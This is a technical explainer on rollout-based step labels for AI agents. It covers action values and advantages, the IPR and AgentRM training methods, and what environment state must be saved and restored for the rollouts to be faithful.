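# Labeling the steps of AI agents by rollouts from restored states

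## What a rollout label is and why agent steps need one

An AI agent is a language model that acts in an environment in a loop, reading an observation, choosing an action and reading the result. When an agent shops on a website, repairs a network or edits a code base, a program can usually test whether the finished job is right, but testing each action along the way is much harder. A rollout label is one way to do it. Researchers restore the environment to the state just after an action and let an agent finish the task from there several times. Each attempt is a rollout, and the action's label is the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers use the labels to compare actions and to train models that score single steps.

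### One run on a ticketing website

Suppose an agent must buy two adjacent seats for a Saturday evening concert for at most 120 dollars in total, with the payment card already stored in the account. The agent receives a page as text or as a screenshot, clicks or types something, and receives the next page. A step is one action and the observation that follows it, and this run takes twenty steps. When the agent stops, a script called the outcome check searches the site's order table and returns 1 if there is exactly one new order with the right date, adjacent seats and an acceptable total, and 0 otherwise.

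Two things build up during a run, the environment state and the agent context. The environment state is everything outside the model that affects what happens next, including the open page, the cookies, the cart on the server, the temporary hold on two seats, and the rows in the database. The agent context is the text and images that the model has seen and written so far. They overlap only in part. On the ticketing site, for example, a seat hold that lapses after ten minutes belongs to the environment state but may not appear in the context. *WebOperator* (2025), which presents a search method for web agents, notes that the full state can include database entries and browser cookies that the agent cannot access. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the same distinction,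 using one symbol for the hidden state of the environment and another for the agent's history of observations and actions.

### What the final result leaves open

Suppose the outcome check returns 0. The agent may have picked the wrong date at step 4, accepted two separate single seats at step 11, or added insurance at step 17 that pushed the total over the limit. The check gives one bit for all twenty actions, so it doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

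The simplest fix is to copy the run's result onto every step, so that all twenty get a 0. But the agent also opens the Saturday listing at step 1 in successful runs, where the same action gets a 1. *TGPO* (2025), on reinforcement learning for web agents, describes this as a label conflict across runs. Averaging the labels over many runs would resolve the conflict only for steps that many runs share, and runs on a real site tend to diverge after a few clicks. Mistakes in successful runs also get a 1, as when an agent puts the wrong seats in the cart, removes them and then buys the right ones.

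Long runs make this worse. Zainullina and colleagues calculate that if an agent makes 80% of its decisions correctly, the chance of an error-free run can fall as 0.8 to the power of the number of steps, which is about 1% for twenty steps. They add that the real figure depends on how well the model corrects itself. Self-correction matters a good deal for agents, since most long successful runs probably contain an error that the agent later repaired.

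A person or another model can mark the steps of a mathematical solution right or wrong reasonably well, because a line of algebra either follows from the previous one or does not. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that actions in agent tasks have no such clear-cut correctness. A click that opens the wrong page does little harm if the agent presses the back button at once. Conversely, an agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like a move away from the goal but is necessary.

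The same action can also help in one state and harm in another. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) make this point about shell commands in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, where ten models repaired faults in an emulated computer network, one command per turn. About half of the actions in their runs were inspections that changed nothing. An inspection is worthless if judged by its effect on the environment, but without it the agent may have to guess the next command.

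A better way to judge an action is by how likely the task is to succeed after the agent takes it. This likelihood is defined even for detours, inspections and errors that the agent can undo.

### Action value, state value and advantage

To make the question exact, one first has to fix who finishes the task. The rollout policy, written π, is the model that produces the rollouts, with its prompt and sampling settings. Let s stand for the situation before an action, meaning the environment state and the agent context together, and let a be the action. Then

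$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = P(\text{success} \mid \text{take } a \text{ in } s,\ \text{then follow } \pi)$$

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The action value Q is the probability that the rollout policy π succeeds after taking this action in this state. The state value V is the probability that π succeeds from the state when it chooses the next action, so V is the average of Q over the actions π might choose. The advantage A is Q minus V, which measures how much this action raises or lowers the chance of success compared with π's average choice. All three depend on π, since a strong model may succeed from a state where a weaker one would fail.

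The labeler estimates Q from the fraction of rollouts that succeed, because Q can't be observed directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the concert page offers two buttons, "Choose on seat map" and "Best available". The labeler runs eight rollouts after each click, all from the same restored state. Six end in a correct order after "Choose on seat map" and one does after "Best available", so the estimates of Q are 0.75 and 0.125. If the rollout policy clicks "Choose on seat map" 60% of the time in this state and "Best available" otherwise, the estimate of V is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5.

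| Action | Successful rollouts | Mean label (estimates Q) | Any-success label | Estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on seat map | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Best available | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | −0.375 |

The mean label is the share of rollouts that succeed. Several papers instead use the any-success label, which is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise. Here the any-success label is the same for both buttons.

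The agent can still succeed after clicking "Best available". In the one rollout that did, it might have seen that the seats were in different rows, emptied the cart and started again. If the site clearly warned about split seats, more rollouts would recover this way and the label would rise. Because the label already includes the chance of recovery, no one has to decide separately how serious the bad click was.

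Q already ranks the two buttons, but it mixes the quality of an action with the difficulty of the situation. In a very easy task almost every action has a Q near 1, including pointless ones, and in a run that is already lost even a sensible action has a Q near 0. The advantage subtracts V from Q to remove the part that the action did not cause. Going to the login page has an advantage of about zero if the agent would have logged in anyway, and a positive advantage if the agent often fails to log in.

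In practice the labeler seldom knows how often the policy would choose each action, and there is a way around this. If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, the value of an action equals the value of the state it leads to, and the advantage becomes a difference between two state values:

$$A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

If an action always leads to the same next state, rollouts from the states before and after it are enough to estimate its advantage. Labarta and colleagues define an estimated advantage for network commands this way. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) rely on the same identity in *VinePPO*, a method for training language models on mathematics. They note that it holds because text generation is deterministic, since adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. A ticketing site may not be deterministic. If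 "Best available" assigns seats at random, the recorded run contains only one of the possible allocations. Rollouts from there measure the value of having received those seats, whereas the value of the click is an average over all the allocations.

Each advantage is the difference between successive values of V, so when the advantages of all the steps in a run are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final result minus the chance of success at the start. If the agent began the concert task with a 50% chance and failed, its twenty advantages sum to −0.5, and the labels show at which steps its chance of success fell. In many runs only a few steps will matter. Kazemnejad and colleagues measured advantages on competition mathematics problems and found that most reasoning steps had little or none. In the solution they use as an illustration, one step supplied the key insight,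 and the model always finished correctly after it.

### From backgammon to mathematics

The word "rollout" comes from backgammon, where players estimate how good a position is by playing it out to the end many times with different dice rolls. Tesauro and Galperin (1996) turned this into an algorithm in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*. For each legal move, their program made the move, let a fixed player choose every later move for both sides, recorded the points at the end of the game, and averaged over the trials. It then played the move with the best average. Candidate moves often differ by only about 0.01 points, so telling them apart without pruning took on the order of 10,000 trials per move.

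A simple neural network that lost 0.52 points per game against TD-Gammon, Tesauro's strong backgammon program, lost only 0.01 when it chose its moves by rollouts, even though the same network made all the decisions inside those rollouts. Tesauro and Galperin also had about 800 test positions in which TD-Gammon had rolled out every legal play, and they used the results to grade other players' individual decisions. These grades were rollout labels, though the term was not yet in use. They also stated the method's main requirement, that one must be able to simulate the environment, and remarked that this "doesn't seem to be an undue burden".

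*What Makes a Good Move?* (2026), on learning to act in visual worlds, traces later work in reinforcement learning from that kind of move comparison, through methods that use the preferred action at a sampled state as a training label, to step labels for language models. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to mathematical reasoning. Until then, people had paid annotators to judge each line of a model's solution. Wang, Li and colleagues instead defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the "completer", continued the solution from that step eight times, and a program compared each final answer with the known one. They defined both the mean label and the any-success label, which they called soft and hard estimation. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the any-success label agreed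 with human judgment on 86% of the 160 steps they annotated by hand.

Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, developed nearly the same procedure at the same time for logical reasoning, using the number of successful completions as the label. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, sampled eight continuations per step on mathematics and short programming tasks and labeled the step 1 only if the number of successes exceeded a threshold.

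Math-Shepherd is the name of a model, and readers can easily confuse such a model with the rollout labels used to train it. A rollout label is a measurement of one step in one recorded run, and it exists only after the rollouts have been run. A process reward model is trained to score single steps, often on many thousands of such labels, and can then score a new step with no rollouts. Jiao and colleagues train one because simulating every step of every new solution would take too much computation, and because individual labels are noisy, since they depend on how capable the completing model is. The trained model smooths some of that noise but adds errors of its own, particularly on steps unlike those in its training data. When a paper reports "step scores", readers therefore have to find out whether it means rollout labels or a trained model's scores.

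Training methods use the labels in different ways. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) used about 200,000 reasoning trajectories and kept the estimated share of successes as the target probability, so a label near 0.5 influences the model less than one near 0 or 1. Some evidence suggests that step labels are worth the extra effort compared with copying the final result. Chen and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model both ways and tested it on hand-annotated school mathematics problems, where it reached 87.6% accuracy with step labels and 77.4% with outcome labels. However, this result is limited to mathematics and small models.

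### A text can be continued, a world has to be restored

In the mathematics work, the state of a half-finished solution is its text, so continuing it eight times only requires giving the model the same text eight times. Kazemnejad and colleagues build their method on this property and contrast it with the usual reinforcement learning environment, which can be reset only to the beginning.

An agent's first eleven steps are also recorded as text, but they have changed the environment too. The agent has logged in, the server is holding two seats, and the cart has a total. If a model gets only the transcript, its next click lands on a site where none of this has happened. The transcript shows seats in the cart, but the cart is empty. Eight rollouts can't share one restored site either, because once one of them buys the seats, the others can't. Each rollout needs its own copy of the environment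 as it stood after step 11, together with the matching agent context.

Ordinary test environments do not let users return to an arbitrary step. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of self-hosted websites, packages each site with its database in a Docker image, a file from which one can start a fresh, isolated copy of the software. Because some tasks change the site's data, users delete the running copy and start a new one, which takes from a few seconds to a minute. This returns the site to its state before step 1. Zainullina and colleagues (2025) call an environment non-serializable if one cannot save and reload its state at an arbitrary step and each action changes the state in place, perhaps irreversibly. They put the environments of Docker-based coding agents in this class and chose search methods that never return to an earlier state.

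Other researchers do restore the state. Xi and colleagues describe applying the Math-Shepherd recipe to agents by running rollouts from the state after each action of a recorded run, and call it effective but expensive. For every continuation, Labarta and colleagues rebuilt their emulated network, injected the original faults again and repeated the recorded commands up to the chosen point. *Planarian* (2026), a system for running agents, provides basic operations for saving, rolling back and copying the environment, for both local and remote state.

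*PRO-CUA* (2026), a training method for agents that operate a computer, grades candidate actions without executing them. It samples several candidates at each recorded state, and a process reward model grades each as good or bad based on the task, the earlier actions and an annotated screenshot. This saves the browser work, but the method never observes what an action does. If "Best available" assigns seats in different rows, for example, the model has to infer that from the button.

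## Labeling one recorded run step by step

The labeler first records a seed run by letting an agent attempt the task once and saving the environment state and the agent context after every action. The labeler then restores each saved state N times, lets the rollout policy finish the task from there, and counts the attempts that pass the outcome check.

```
label_run(task, seed_agent, rollout_policy, N):

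    // pass 1: record the seed run
    env      = reset(task)
    context  = [task instruction, first observation]
    saved[0] = save(env, context)
    T = 0
    while seed_agent has not stopped and T < step_limit:
        T = T + 1
        action[T]      = seed_agent(context)
        observation[T] = env.execute(action[T])
        context        = context + [action[T], observation[T]]
        saved[T]       = save(env, context)
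    result = outcome_check(env)

    // pass 2: finish the task N times from each saved state
    for t = 0 to T-1:
        k[t] = 0
        repeat N times:
            (env2, context2) = restore(saved[t])
            let rollout_policy continue from context2 in env2
                until it stops or has taken step_limit - t actions
            k[t] = k[t] + outcome_check(env2)
        mean[t] = k[t] / N
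    mean[T] = result

    // turn the counts into labels and store them
    for t = 1 to T:
        store(task, t, action[t], observation[t],
              mean[t], mean[t] - mean[t-1], k[t] and N (if t < T),
              rollout policy with version, prompt and sampling settings,
              version of the outcome check)
```

The second pass starts at t = 0, before the first action. Rollouts from there estimate the chance of success at the start, which the labeler needs to tell whether the first action helped. The state after the last action needs no rollouts because the run is over and the outcome check has already returned its result. A run of T actions therefore takes T × N rollouts, with N from each state. Most of the engineering is in the `restore` function, which either loads a snapshot (a saved copy of the environment) or replays the recorded actions to reach the state.

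Most environments limit the number of actions, and a rollout should get only the actions that remain. If the limit is 20 and the rollout starts after action 12, the rollout policy should have 8 left. With a fresh limit of 20, it could repair mistakes that the original agent had no time to repair, and the labels late in the run would be too high. If a server crashes during a rollout, the labeler should run that rollout again, because counting it as a failure would lower the step's label for a reason unrelated to the step.

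The record should include the number of successes and N, because a reader can compute any of the labels below from those two counts but can't recover the counts from a 0 or 1 label. It should also identify the exact version of the rollout policy, because if the labeler later trains that model further, the old labels will still describe the earlier version.

### A failed run of six actions

Suppose an agent on the ticketing website has to move a booking from Friday to Saturday. The outcome check looks up the original order and returns 1 if its date is now Saturday and 0 otherwise. The agent takes six actions and fails. The labeler runs eight rollouts from the start and eight from the state after each of the first five actions, 48 in all. The counts here are invented.

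| Action | Successful rollouts from the state after it | Mean label | Any-success label | Change from previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | | |
| 1. Open the account menu | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Open the Friday booking | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| 3. Click "Cancel booking" | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4. Scroll through the cancellation terms | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
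| 5. Click "Confirm cancellation" | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 6. Declare the task finished | none; the run failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The "Cancel booking" button only opens a form. In two of the eight rollouts from that point, the agent closes the form, finds the "Change date" button and succeeds. In the other six, it cancels the booking. After action 5 the original order no longer exists, so no rollout can pass the check.

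The mean label drops from 0.75 to 0.25 at action 3, where a person reading the run would probably place the mistake. The any-success label stays at 1 through action 4 and drops to 0 at action 5. A model trained on the any-success labels would learn that opening the cancellation form is as good as opening the booking.

The harmless scrolling at action 4 also gets a mean label of 0.25, because the run was already likely to fail. The change from the previous step, which estimates the advantage, is 0 for that action. The drop is smaller at action 5 than at action 3, although action 5 is the only one the agent can't undo. Once the form was open, the rollout policy canceled in most attempts, so most of the chance of success was lost before the agent confirmed. A more careful rollout policy would close the form more often, and then more of the drop would come at action 5.

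### From counts to labels

The mean label keeps the most information and is the natural choice for ranking actions by value. *TSR* (2026), which trains agents for tasks with many turns, uses it during data collection. In one variant, the current policy proposes several actions at each point and plays each one out to the end of the task. Each action's score is the average final reward of its continuations, and a greedy version of the search commits to the action with the highest score.

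Work on agents has also adopted the any-success label from mathematics, and Xi and colleagues describe it as the usual choice. If the outcome check is sound, one success proves that the task was still feasible after the action, whereas a low share of successes may only mean that the rollout policy is weak. The label suits mathematics, where a wrong line seldom leads to the right answer, but on a website an agent can recover from most wrong clicks, so the label will be 1 for nearly every action up to the first irreversible one. It also depends on N, since more attempts make a lucky success more likely.

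A threshold on the number of successes, which Chen and colleagues used, lies between these. With a threshold of four successes in eight, actions 1 and 2 of the booking run get a 1 and the rest get a 0, which is about right. With a higher threshold, action 1 gets a 0 although it changed nothing. On a harder task, where the agent succeeds once in eight attempts from the start, either threshold would probably fail by giving almost every action a 0.

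The change from the previous step avoids this because each action has its own baseline. *STeCa* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this change to find where an agent goes wrong in simulated household tasks. It compared the mean label of the agent's action with that of the expert action just before it, and marked the agent's action as a deviation if the difference was below zero. The paper describes a "significantly lower" value, but its threshold of zero counts any drop. It used five rollouts per action, and with so few, chance produces many drops. If an action leaves the agent's chance of success at one half, the estimate after it will be lower than the estimate before it in about 38% of cases.

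Some methods combine value and change. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a label for mathematics that adds the current model's estimated chance of reaching the right answer to the improvement that a separate reference model shows over the previous step. Similarly, Xi and colleagues train their process reward model for agents with one loss term for the action value and another for the difference between neighboring action values. Combining the two is useful because change alone gives a harmless click the same 0 in a promising run as in a hopeless one, and someone choosing which of several half-finished runs to continue needs to tell those runs apart.

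### Whose run to label

If the seed runs come from the agent under study, the labels cover the states that this agent reaches, including the results of its typical mistakes. But a weak agent may ruin a twenty-step run at step 3, and the labeler will then waste most of the rollouts confirming that every later step has a value of zero. These runs also contain few good examples of the late stages of a task, because the agent has usually made a serious mistake by then.

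Expert runs come from people or from a stronger model, and they stay close to success throughout. But they contain few mistakes, so their labels are mostly high and offer little contrast. The choice of seed agent also affects what the changes in label from step to step mean. When the seed agent and the rollout policy are the same, the changes average zero over many runs, since an agent can't do better on average than its own average. An expert usually picks better actions than the rollout policy would, so its changes are positive on average. A change of zero on an expert's step may therefore mean that the step was ordinary, or that the rollout policy is too weak to make use of it.

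One can also combine the two sources by following the expert's run and having the agent branch off at every step. The first method to use rollout labels throughout the training of a language agent worked this way.

### IPR

Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced a training method called IPR in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, and presented it as the first use of step-level supervision in training language agents. The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, so the absolute scores don't show how well current agents perform. Later methods still use the IPR procedure with small changes.

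Xiong and colleagues worked in three environments. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent searches and clicks to buy a product that matches an instruction. In InterCodeSQL, it queries a database to answer a question, and in ALFWorld it carries out household tasks in a text simulation, such as cooling a potato and putting it in the microwave. The ALFWorld score shows only success or failure. The other two environments give partial credit between 0 and 1, for example when the agent buys a product with some of the requested attributes, so the average over their rollouts estimates an expected score rather than a probability of success.

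They first fine-tuned the agent on expert runs. GPT-4 produced many of these, and for WebShop and InterCodeSQL they kept only runs with high scores. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned agent, the "scorer", then served as the rollout policy. They define the label of action $a_t$ as

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{c\,\sim\,\pi_s(\cdot\,\mid\,h_{t-1})}\big[R(h_{t-1},c)\big]$$

where $s_t$ is the environment state, $h_{t-1}$ is the task instruction with the history up to and including step $t-1$, $c$ is a continuation that the scorer $\pi_s$ writes from step $t$ to the end of the run, and $R$ is the final score from the environment. In practice they averaged the final scores of N = 5 rollouts, sampled at temperature 1 so that the attempts would differ. For the last action they used the run's own final score. Freezing the scorer has the advantage that labels from different training rounds stay comparable,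 since the same policy produced all of them.

Xiong and colleagues used the labels to find the agent's mistakes. At each step t of an expert run, the agent received the expert's first t − 1 steps as its own history and continued alone to the end. The scorer then rolled out both the expert's action and the agent's action from the same state. The agent's action counted as a mistake if its label was lower than the expert's by more than a set margin and the agent's run also ended with a lower score than the expert's. The margin was 0.5 for ALFWorld, 0.1 for InterCodeSQL and 0.01 for WebShop. With five rollouts and a pass-or-fail result, labels are multiples of 0.2, so the ALFWorld margin requires the expert's action to succeed in at least three more rollouts than the agent's. The WebShop margin is so small that almost any lower label meets it, so what counts as a mistake there depends mostly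 on the final score.

Each mistake produced a contrastive pair, made up of the expert's continuation from step t and the agent's. The agent then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred of two texts more likely relative to the other. Each continuation extends to the end of its run, so the label decides where the comparison begins, but the training signal also covers all later steps. The training also used pairs of whole runs and the expert runs themselves, and the cycle of exploring, labeling and training repeated for up to four rounds.

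### Whether IPR holds the action fixed

Implementing IPR's formula literally would leave out the action that needs a label. The history $h_{t-1}$ stops before action $a_t$, and the continuation $c$ begins with step t, so the scorer would pick a new action at step t in every rollout. The label would then estimate V, the value of the state before the action.

The rest of the method makes sense only if the rollouts keep the action fixed and start after it. The method compares the labels of two actions that share one history. Under the literal reading, both labels would have the same expected value, so any gap would be due to chance. Xiong and colleagues also define $s_t$ as the state that action $a_t$ produces, and they label the last action with the result of the run it came from. Wang and colleagues, who cite IPR for their own labels in STeCa, write the formula with the action and its observation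 inside the history, which clearly gives Q. So the formula in the IPR paper is probably off by one index, and the labels estimate Q.

The same error would be hard to notice in a labeling script. In the booking example, rollouts from the state before each action would give actions 1 to 5 the labels 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. These labels look plausible, but the big drop falls on the harmless scrolling after "Cancel booking" instead of on "Cancel booking" itself. A simple test is to take a run with one obvious, irreversible mistake and check whether the drop falls on that action or the next one.

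### What the labels gained in IPR

Xiong and colleagues compared IPR with several other ways of training the same model. The most informative comparison is with ETO, an earlier method that also learns from pairs of runs but compares only whole runs, by their final scores. Another method, Step-PPO, uses step-level rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores are averages on test tasks, multiplied by 100.

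| Training method (Llama-2-7B) | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert runs only | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| IPR without the step-level pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | not reported | 70.2 |

The paper reports relative gains over ETO of 2.5% to 7.2%, which correspond to 1.7 to 4.1 points. The test sets are small, with 200 tasks each for WebShop and InterCodeSQL and 140 and 134 for the two parts of ALFWorld, so the 2.3-point gain on new ALFWorld tasks amounts to about three tasks. The scores for IPR and ETO are also the best from any training round, and a team that had fixed the number of rounds in advance might have stopped at a worse one. On WebShop, IPR scored 63.6 after the first round, 71.3 after the fourth and 68.1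 after the fifth, a drop that Xiong and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

The last row of the table is better evidence for the labels themselves, because it removes only the step-level pairs from training, and the score falls by 3.3 to 4.9 points. But Step-PPO also learned from step-level rewards and did worse than ETO on two of the three environments, so how a method uses the labels seems to matter about as much as having them. IPR also beat ETO on WebShop by 3.3 to 5.8 points with three other models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. The paper checks the labels directly against a hand-written scoring rule for WebShop pages.

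With a closely related 7-billion-parameter model, STeCa reports a further gain over IPR, averaging 70.9 against 68.6 across ALFWorld and a second household environment. This gain can't be credited to STeCa's change-based labels, because its training data also differ from IPR's. After finding the first deviation in a run, Wang and colleagues had a strong language model write a reflection that corrected the wrong action to the expert's, then trained the agent on the repaired run.

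### Replacing the rollouts with a reward model

Rollouts are slow, so Xiong and colleagues tested whether a trained model could replace them. They used rollouts to label 70,000 WebShop actions from Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and trained a Llama-2-7B model to predict the label from the history and the action. At five rollouts per action, the labeling took up to 350,000 rollouts, so the model saves time only if it later scores many new actions. They then ran IPR again with this process reward model in place of the scorer.

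| Agent trained on WebShop | Labels from rollouts | Labels from the reward model | No step labels (ETO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71.3 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 72.2 | 70.7 | 68.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.0 | 70.6 | 66.2 |

For Llama-2-7B, the reward model gave a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 3.9 from rollouts. For Llama-3-8B, it gave about three quarters of the gain from rollouts, even though the reward model's training data included none of that agent's actions. This is some evidence that a reward model can work for agents it wasn't trained on. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap is due to the reward model's less accurate estimates. These results come from one environment with runs of at most ten turns, and they list the use of a single task as a limitation.

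### Labels from a search tree

IPR uses each set of rollouts to label one step, then discards them. If several rollouts also branch from the states that a rollout passes through, they form a tree in which every branching point has descendants that succeeded or failed. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) labels steps this way for models that solve problems with a code interpreter. Each branching point's value comes from the finished solutions below it, so a branch that calls the interpreter gets a large advantage if it reaches the right answer while its plain-text siblings fail.

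In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this for agents, using a search that chooses where to branch. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a quarter of the expert runs for WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld (a simulation of simple science experiments). They grew one tree for each of the remaining tasks, without using expert runs. Each tree grew over 40 iterations, each with the same four stages.

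1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly moves to the child with the highest sum of its current value and a bonus that shrinks the more often the search has visited it, until it reaches a state with no children.
2. Expansion. The agent samples five next actions there, and the search merges identical ones.
3. Simulation. The agent plays each new state out to the end once, always choosing its most likely output, and the final score becomes the state's first value.
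4. Backpropagation. The search passes the new values up the tree, and every state above updates its value V and its visit count N.

For k distinct new actions leading to states $s'_1,\dots,s'_k$, the update for a state s on the path is

$$V(s)\leftarrow\frac{V(s)\,N(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}V(s'_i)}{N(s)+k},\qquad N(s)\leftarrow N(s)+k$$

so V is a running average of all the results below s. A newly added state rests on a single attempt, and in an environment that reports only success or failure its value is 0 or 1. Xia and colleagues therefore dropped every state with fewer than three visits. This removes the states that the search tried once and never came back to, and leaves those whose value averages several different continuations.

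These values aren't quite the same as the mean label of the procedure above, though both average final scores. The search returns more often to branches that have done well, so their results weigh more in the average, and the value moves toward what the agent could achieve by trying several continuations and pursuing the best. Merging identical actions also changes the weights. If one button always leads to success, another never does, and the agent clicks the first in four samples out of five, its own chance of success is 0.8. After merging, each button counts once and the average is 0.5. Neither effect matters much if the labels only have to rank states for training a reward model, but they make an AgentRM value an unreliable estimate of the probability that the agent succeeds from that state.

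Xia and colleagues trained a reward model on the surviving states and used it to pick the best of five complete runs. This raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter agent without fine-tuning from 52.7 to 61.5 over nine kinds of tasks, six of which the reward model had not trained on. The average was 54.7 with a reward model that learned step scores indirectly, from the final results of 16 complete runs per task, and 52.1 with an untrained model as the judge. This is decent evidence that step labels carry information that final results lack, but it doesn't show whether the tree was necessary, because the comparison includes no reward model trained on plain rollouts from recorded runs.

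The labels also transferred to stronger agents. The reward model had seen only states sampled by the 8-billion-parameter agent, yet it raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 agent from 62.4 to 74.9. With Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, the average rose by 7.2 points, but the score on one set of tool-use tasks fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

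## What has to be saved before a state can be restored

If the labeler's `restore` function misses part of the state, the rollouts start from a situation that the seed run never reached, often without an error. For example, a labeler might restore the ticketing site's database but not the browser's cookies. All eight rollouts after step 11 then start logged out, some run out of steps, and action 11 gets a low label although it was harmless.

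### The parts of the state

| Part | On the ticketing site | What happens if the restore misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Page and JavaScript memory | A half-filled seat form, an open menu | The context describes a filled form, but the form is empty |
| Cookies and server session | The login, the cart tied to it | Rollouts start logged out, or the server rejects the old cookie |
| Database rows and counters | Orders, seat holds, the next order number | An earlier rollout's purchase is still there, or new orders get unexpected numbers |
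| Files | A downloaded ticket, an installed program | The agent can't open a file that it saved three steps earlier |
| Running processes | The web server, the job that releases old seat holds | Requests fail, or holds never lapse |
| Clock | The ten-minute limit on a seat hold | Every hold has lapsed by the time the rollouts start |
| Random seeds | The seats that "Best available" assigns | Results differ from the seed run for no visible reason |
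| Remote services | The payment provider, the mail server | The provider has charged the card for an order that no longer exists |
| Agent context | The task, the pages seen, the actions taken | The agent repeats finished work or relies on work that never happened |

The server's clock is easy to overlook, but it has to be saved too, because labelers often run the rollouts hours or days after the seed run. If the restored server uses the real time, it releases the held seats at once, and the rollouts fail for a reason unrelated to the action. The server's clock should therefore be set back to the time of the snapshot. It must also keep running from there, since a stopped clock would let a slow rollout succeed when it should have lost its seats.

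Each rollout used for labeling should get a new server seed. If the restored server continues from the saved state of its random number generator, the next click on "Best available" may assign the same seats in all eight rollouts, and the label then depends on that one draw. The model also needs a different sampling seed for each rollout, or the eight rollouts may be identical. To test whether a restore is faithful, it is better to reuse the old seed, because any difference then points to an error.

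Saving the transcript is not enough to restore the agent's context, because the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop, may shorten or summarize old observations before the model sees them. The agent would then see more in a rollout from the full transcript than it saw in the seed run. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for restarting failed coding runs from saved states, therefore pairs each saved environment with the context that the harness retained at that point.

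The context must not contain anything new either. After a rollback, *Planarian* adds a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts to the context, so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistakes. This helps an agent finish a task, but it would spoil a label, because the eighth rollout's context would include the results of the first seven. Such information can have a large effect. Liu and colleagues restarted failed runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on a benchmark of 113 long coding tasks. The share of solved tasks reached 85.8% when each restart began with a turn that the model had written after reading why the run failed, and 49.6% without that turn. Part of the gap may come from the number of restarts, which was 325 with the turn and 183 without it.

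### Saving everything at the same moment

The saved parts must also belong to the same moment. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, a system that recovers agent training runs after crashes, call this prefix consistency. They write the state after action k as

$$P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k)$$

where $L_k$ is the agent context, $F_k$ the files, and $R_k$ the running processes with their memory. All three must reflect the same first k actions. Belayer therefore saves a state only after an action has returned. It pauses every process in the container, copies the files and the memory while nothing can change, and marks the copy as usable only when both parts are complete. If a crash interrupts the copying, the previous copy remains the valid one.

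Many common tools save only one of these parts. Git restores committed source files, but not untracked files, build results or installed packages. A copy of the container's changed files includes those but leaves out the running processes, and a process checkpoint saves memory without files. In their paper on *DeltaBox*, an agent sandbox built for fast rollback, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain why restoring only one part causes problems. If only the files are restored, a program that is still running holds the contents of files that no longer exist, and if only the program is restored, it works on files that later actions have changed. They also note that two widely used coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the code with Git and so lose the state of running processes.

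A badly timed snapshot can also separate a request from its result. Suppose the ticketing server has recorded a payment but the confirmation page has not yet reached the agent. In a snapshot taken then, the order is paid in the database but unpaid in the agent's context, and many rollouts will try to pay again. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026), on forking agent runs safely, argues that systems that offer forks should specify whether a fork may fall between a request and its outcome. Under its proposal, a system can grant a fork, refuse it with a reason, or grant it on a condition, for example that the fork receives the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

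In a shell, a snapshot is safe to take once the command has finished. A browser has no such clear signal, because a page may keep loading data after the click has returned. The labeler has to wait until the page has settled, or the snapshot will capture it half loaded.

### From a search tool to a live website

A read-only search tool is the easiest environment to restore. An agent that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents changes nothing, so its context is the whole state, as in the mathematics work. A live search engine may return different results in the rollouts than in the seed run, so saving the context may not be enough.

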